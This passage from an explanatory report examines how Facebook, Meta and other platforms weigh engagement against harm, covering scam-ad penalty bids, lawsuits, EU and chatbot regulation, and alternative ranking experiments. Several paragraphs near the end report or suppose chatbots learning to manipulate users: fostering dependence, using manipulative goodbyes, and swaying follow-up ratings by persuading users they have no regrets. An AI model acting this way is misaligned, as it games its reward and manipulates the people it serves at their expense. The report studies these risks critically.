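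Subtracting a fixed number of points, as X does, would not have helped against a score of a billion either. Facebook needed to limit how far the formula could raise a post's score, or remove the worst posts. It lowered one of the largest boosts immediately after the US Capitol riot in January 2021, when it cut the maximum weight for live video from 600 to 60.

### Penalties that cost engagement

One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the software predicted that people would comment on or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this signal for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

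Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. MSI was the measure that rewarded resharing, so this condition made it very hard for the proposal to succeed.

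Limiting the change to certain topics also meant relying on a classifier to recognise them. In its plan for countries at risk of violence, Facebook's team noted that the civic classifier missed a lot of content in many of those countries, and proposed a test that removed the signal for every post. In August 2021, the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said the drawbacks of using engagement to rank sensitive topics had come to outweigh the benefits.

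In 2020, another team surveyed users on whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, then demoted those posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this reduced objectionable content but also reduced how often people opened Facebook.

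An internal summary described the first results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team tried again with a weaker demotion that covered a larger set of posts. This version left more objectionable content in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it. The team was adjusting λ by hand, much as the self-adjusting algorithm does, but the team lowered the penalty until visits recovered instead of raising it until harm was acceptable.

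Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the reporters had no authority to make decisions. The approved version still penalised bad posts, so users probably saw fewer of them than they would have with no penalty. Roose and colleagues give no figures for the drop in visits or the difference in harm, so outsiders cannot judge whether the trade-off was reasonable.

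Some stronger measures were temporary from the start. After the November 2020 election, Facebook gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more prominent. Some employees wanted to keep the calmer feed, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

### When a penalty becomes a price

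Meta has also charged advertisers a penalty for suspected fraud. This penalty concerns advertising revenue instead of engagement, but the trade-off is similar and the documents contain more numbers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the 2025 reporting on these documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it.

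Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, and staff called these higher prices "penalty bids". If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 of them are scammers, but all 100 can keep advertising if they pay the higher price.

The effect on Meta's income depends on how many suspicious advertisers pay the higher price. For example, if Meta sells 1,000 scam advertisements at $5 each, it earns $5,000. If it raises the price to $8 and sells 700, users see 30% fewer scams and Meta earns $5,600. It would earn less than before only if sales fell below 625. Stone said Meta aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced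 harm somewhat, but Meta keeps any extra money it brings in, and none goes to people who lose their savings to scams.

According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. Another document put Meta's income from scam advertisements with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Unless other advertisers bought the space, the team could therefore have blocked less than 4% of that income. Revenue lost from legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

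In China, an anti-fraud team cut the share of Meta's advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Documents link the decision to a change of strategy and input from Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

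The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), they studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed at that level after the centres removed the fine.

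One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. They may also have learned that a fine was the worst that would happen. The fine was small, and a much larger one would presumably have reduced lateness.

A penalty could have this effect on the people who run a feed-ranking algorithm, though not on the algorithm itself, which feels no guilt. Once a company has decided that ten minutes of use offsets one harmful exposure, staff may stop asking whether they should show the material at all. This is speculation, as the day-care study did not involve companies.

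### How law changes the cost

Courts and regulators can raise a company's cost of causing harm. For a company that cares only about profit, a fine deters when the expected payment exceeds the gain:

**probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > profit from the harmful conduct**

In Reuters' documents, Meta's staff compared the fines they expected over scam advertisements, up to $1 billion, with the about $7 billion a year the company earned from the highest-risk ones. According to one document, the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, although Stone denied that this was company policy.

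Taiwanese regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an advertiser whose identity it had not verified. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry credits its stricter rules with a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements, though the ministry also built its own detection system. Meta then shifted part of the harm to other countries by showing some of the blocked advertisements more often there.

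### The American cases

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act largely protects American internet companies from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young people have therefore sued over product design, including autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so a feed never ends.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of these cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said she had become addicted as a child. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible. Meta's share is $4.2 million, or about 13 minutes of its 2024 revenue.

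The verdict is not final. The trial judge refused the companies' requests for a new trial in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. The evidence on that question is mixed, as described earlier, and a jury's finding about one woman does not settle it.

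The amount matters mainly because there are thousands of similar claims. A thousand awards of the same size would cost Meta $4.2 billion. The largest payment so far came in August, when Meta settled with state attorneys general for $17.1 billion, according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026). Other reports put the total at about $18 billion. Either sum is more than a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue.

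Meta also agreed to change its products for teenagers. In a statement quoted in Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*, it describes the terms as strict time limits, no access at night and no notifications during school hours. These terms limit engagement directly, so they can work without a classifier that recognises harm, but they don't necessarily change what the feed rewards. Part of the deal depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Otherwise, teenagers who reached Meta's limits could switch to another feed.

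Other cases have had mixed results:

| Case | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta | Jury penalty of $375 million in March; total penalties later reached $942 million | Meta said it would appeal the jury's verdict |
| Second Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers | Settlements with TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap | Ended during jury selection, so no verdict |
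| Claims by four school districts | A California appeals court refused to revive them in November | A win for the companies |
| Google, Meta and TikTok's challenge to a California law on addictive features for children | None yet | Filed by early November |

The last three rows draw on Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, Curley's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (2026), and Benzinga's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue California Over Gavin Newsom's Law* (2026). In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the case concerned data privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal that order too.

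A settlement does not establish that a company broke the law. The pending lawsuits allege that the companies knowingly set out to addict children, and the companies deny it.

### European rules on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would be about $9.9 billion, based on 2024 revenue. The Act also lets the Commission accept binding promises from a company, and in August 2024 TikTok promised to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave people points for activities such as watching videos.

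In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, so it challenged how TikTok ranks content as well as the features around the ranking. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can contest before the Commission makes a final decision.

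### Rules for companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision. An operator can therefore comply with these rules and still reward its chatbot for longer conversations.

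China has gone further, with new rules that bar companies from offering virtual companions to minors, as Szalavitz (2026) notes in *Having struggled with addiction, I’m staying away from AI chatbots*. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also published a draft that proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave a conversation, and a ban on making users' dependence a design goal. Requiring an easy exit could directly address the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. The ban would be harder to enforce, because a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to encourage dependence without anyone choosing that goal.

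## Replacing or correcting the engagement term

Companies could change what they reward instead of adding penalties or limits. They could give weight to other signals alongside engagement, or drop engagement from the formula. Researchers and companies have tried several such changes on real feeds, but for chatbots they are still mostly proposals.

### Surveys, quality scores and user controls

The fullest public account of industry practice is by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. It grew out of a day-long workshop for 18 people, who between them represented seven large platforms and several research institutions. Where possible, it backs up their claims with published or leaked company documents. It covers three kinds of signal that a ranker can use alongside engagement:

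| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about an item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few people answer |
| Quality score, the same for every viewer | A classifier's rating of a video as tabloid-style | Someone has to define quality |
| User control | "See less like this" | Few people use it |

Platforms usually add these signals to the engagement score. Suppose a platform predicts that a user will watch one video for 10 minutes and rate it two stars, and watch another for 8 minutes and rate it four. The second ranks higher if each star counts for more than one minute of watch time.

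Five of the seven platforms were already using item surveys. Like YouTube, several platforms use a model to predict the missing answers. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

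Surveys are harder for users to manipulate than likes or reports, because the platform chooses whom to ask, but companies can still manipulate them. Workshop participants had often found that small changes in wording produced different answers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could search for an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. A ranker can also exploit errors in the predicted answers, as it can with any proxy.

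User controls are open to everyone, but on most platforms no more than a few percent of users touch any control other than "follow". The default setting matters far more. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

However, the few presses that platforms receive are informative. Facebook trained a model on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, and survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. But people also report posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms cap the effect of reports or give less weight to reports from users who abuse reporting.

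### Why a two-week test can favour the wrong feed

Workshop participants generally believed that many quality scores increase long-term retention when used for ranking, even though they tend to reduce engagement at first. If they are right, ordinary A/B launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks, will reject some changes that would benefit the company.

A long holdout can detect slower effects. A company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on a different version of the product for months or years, then compares them with everyone else. For one such group, Facebook removed some quality terms from the feed's formula, including those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

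YouTube found a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group.

A small effect on departures is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose removing the quality terms immediately raises use per person by 0.5%, but an extra 0.1% of the remaining users leave each month. Compared with the normal feed, total use after t months is:

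**1.005 × 0.999ᵗ**

Use is up by 0.4% after one month, level after five and down by 1.9% after two years. A two-week test would record the gain, but the extra departures would be only about 0.05% of users, which is very hard to detect.

Facebook and YouTube are only two cases, and few details are public. Cunningham and colleagues also state that they think platforms should use such signals more. But the evidence comes from the companies' own experiments, and it fits Chai's finding that the reward that lengthened conversations most improved retention least.

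Long tests give a company that cares about retention reason to correct its engagement term, but not to remove it. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a largely chronological feed. Their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. A 2022 paper reported that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

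Retention is a form of engagement, so a holdout that measures only activity cannot show whether people value the product or use it out of habit. Companies can also survey the holdout group about wellbeing, but ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 standard deviation effect. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in wellbeing.

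Experiments can also reveal engagement tactics that achieve nothing. A model that predicts clicks will send notifications to many people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram's engineers instead estimated how much difference each notification would make. They sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

### Inferring value from behaviour

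Platforms have far more behavioural data than survey answers, so some researchers try to infer what users value from a combination of actions. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a latent variable, one that affects behaviour but isn't directly observed. The designer states what "value" should mean, then builds a statistical model that connects it to behaviour. The ranker can then maximise a post's estimated value instead of its expected clicks.

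Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Half of all posts are valuable to a user, who behaves as follows:

| Action | If the post is valuable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 20% | 25% |
| Like | 10% | 2% |
| Press "not interested" | 0.1% | 2% |

A click alone lowers the probability that the post is valuable from 50% to 44%, because clickbait attracts more clicks. If the actions are otherwise unrelated, a click followed by a like raises the probability to 80%, while a click followed by "not interested" lowers it to about 4%.

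The percentages in the table are difficult to estimate because nobody can observe which posts were valuable. A designer must make an assumption about at least one action, such as that people rarely press "not interested" on a post they value. The method makes such assumptions explicit but cannot show that they are right. The three researchers ran their model on data from millions of Twitter users and evaluated the results qualitatively, which is much weaker evidence than a trial showing that people were better off.

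Return visits may also provide evidence of value. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose visits become more frequent when the usefulness of recommendations exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less frequent otherwise. Interest also declines during extended use, which is why the recommender suggests breaks. The objective is still long-term engagement, so it suggests a break only when that should increase total use.

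A recommender could go further and try to separate visits that reflect value from those driven by temptation. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of events to disentangle usefulness from engagement. One way to do this is to assume that temptation fades faster. Suppose the pull of temptation halves every day and the pull of value halves every 30 days:

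| | Temptation at the start | Value at the start | Total pull after 1 day | Total pull after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational clip | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Useful clip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

A recommender judged on next-day visits would choose the sensational clip, while one judged on visits three days later would choose the useful clip. But habits can also last. In the experiment where people were paid to use their phones less, use stayed lower for more than three weeks after the payments stopped. If a compulsive habit fades as slowly as real value, the two can't be distinguished by the timing of visits.

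### Letting users set the values

Users could also say directly what they want the ranking to favour. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X, using the same 19 values from Schwartz's scale that Epstein and colleagues studied. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's score is:

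**S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉**

Here w is the user's weight and v is the rating. If a user weights caring at 1 and reputation at −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for reputation scores 4 − 1 = 3. The formula has no engagement term, but X's own ranking has already selected the posts.

In the first of two experiments, 141 Americans compared pairs of feeds made from their own "For You" posts. One feed kept X's order, and the other favoured a value important to the participant. People correctly identified the feed that favoured their value in 76% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

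In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to recognise the resulting feed. Those who changed one slider succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Changing still more sliders did not make the feed significantly harder to recognise.

These results show that people can see their choices reflected in a ranking, but not that they prefer such a feed. Each person used the system in a single session, and the researchers did not measure how much engagement a platform would lose. They also found almost no correlation between the order of the new feeds and X's order, and took this as a sign that X's ranking does not reflect what users want. That conclusion is too strong, because a randomly shuffled feed would also have almost no correlation with X's order.

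Such feeds could merely echo personal tastes, the danger that Epstein raised. To prevent this, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person can move a value from its usual level across the population. Low uptake is probably a bigger problem, since few people use the much simpler controls that platforms already offer.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of alternative rankings. The researchers held a contest for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents, took three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the American presidential election. The final sample was 9,386 desktop users, randomly assigned to one of the five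 rankers or to a control group with the usual feeds.

| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
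| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both sides were likely to value |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

Diverse Approval shows how a reward can favour common ground. A language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. The post's score was the lower of the two estimates, and it needed at least 3 to qualify. A post with estimated ratings of 3 from both sides therefore qualified, while one with a 5 and a 2 did not.

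The second ranker in the table still used penalties. It took a score for bridging qualities and subtracted half of a toxicity score and half of a score for persuasive tactics such as moral outrage. It had no engagement term to offset these penalties, though the platforms had already chosen the posts partly by engagement.

Combining all five rankers, the researchers found these differences from the control group:

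| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (affective polarisation) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for opponents | No significant effect |

The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is close to the 2.1-point change that Piccardi and colleagues produced by moving hostile posts down on X, and the new experiment lasted much longer. Add News and the ranker that also demoted toxic posts had the largest effects, about 0.04 standard deviations each.

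The evidence for reduced polarisation is fairly weak. The result was significant only at the 5% level, and it was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test. If none of the rankers had an effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. On the other hand, the estimates for all five rankers pointed in the same direction, and people did most of their browsing on phones, where the extension could not change what they saw.

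The paper's subtitle refers to less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is true only of X. Users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising time spent, so a company may be able to improve a feed and increase its use at the same time. But extra time is not necessarily good for users, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X.

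People also reported slightly worse experiences. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, perhaps because political news is unpleasant or because these rankers replaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. A feed that makes people slightly less hostile to their opponents can therefore also make them slightly less happy with the feed. Someone has to decide which effect matters more, and setting λ requires the same kind of judgement.

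### Training chatbots for longer-term wellbeing

The same question is more pressing for chatbots, because people ask them for advice about their lives. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

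In one example, someone repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but after several weeks of such replies, the person may still be avoiding an honest look at the situation. A reward based on individual replies would never reflect this problem.

The paper describes three ways to reward the longer-term outcome, from cheapest to most expensive:

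1. Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone consider another person's perspective.
2. Train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
3. Ask people days or weeks later how things turned out, and train the chatbot to prefer conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

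For the second method, suppose the model predicts that the user will rate their clarity at 5 out of 10 next month. A comforting reply lowers the prediction to 4 and earns a reward of −1, while a more honest reply raises it to 6 and earns a reward of 1. The rewards over a conversation add up to the total change in the prediction, so the chatbot gains nothing by lowering the prediction and then raising it again. This gives the chatbot feedback after every reply, but clarity may still be the wrong thing to measure.

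Follow-up surveys would be sparse, and the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. The surveys would also require companies to keep sensitive information about users' lives. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent, and using it to evaluate chatbots before training on it. They point out that companies already train on proxies that can affect users' lives and don't check the results.

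A chatbot trained on follow-up answers could also learn to influence those answers. It might persuade users that they have no regrets, or lead them to expect less of their relationships. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned similar tactics, and a longer delay would make such tactics harder to detect.

Every version of the proposal faces the objection that someone must define wellbeing. Letting users choose a role and overrule the chatbot reduces the risk of paternalism, but the company still decides what to measure. Anderson and colleagues mention established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These are better tested than anything a company is likely to invent, though life satisfaction is only one view of what makes a life go well. Rewarding engagement also relies on a view of what is good for users, usually a less defensible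 one.

An opt-in mode may also miss the people who need it most. Few users change their settings, and someone who relies on a chatbot for constant reassurance has little reason to choose a mode that will challenge them. Making it the default for conversations about personal problems would reach more people, but they would not have chosen it.

Developers can apply a written norm to everyone without waiting for follow-up data. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses in training its Claude models, tells them not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest. Such a norm allows for the difference between relying on a chatbot to translate a letter and relying on it as one's only company. Outsiders can also use it to judge the chatbot's behaviour.

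A norm still only matters if it affects training, and whoever grades the replies has to interpret it. A grader that sees one conversation cannot tell whether the user has had the same conversation every night for a month. The norm's wording also matters, as the Meta experiment with rules for supportiveness showed.
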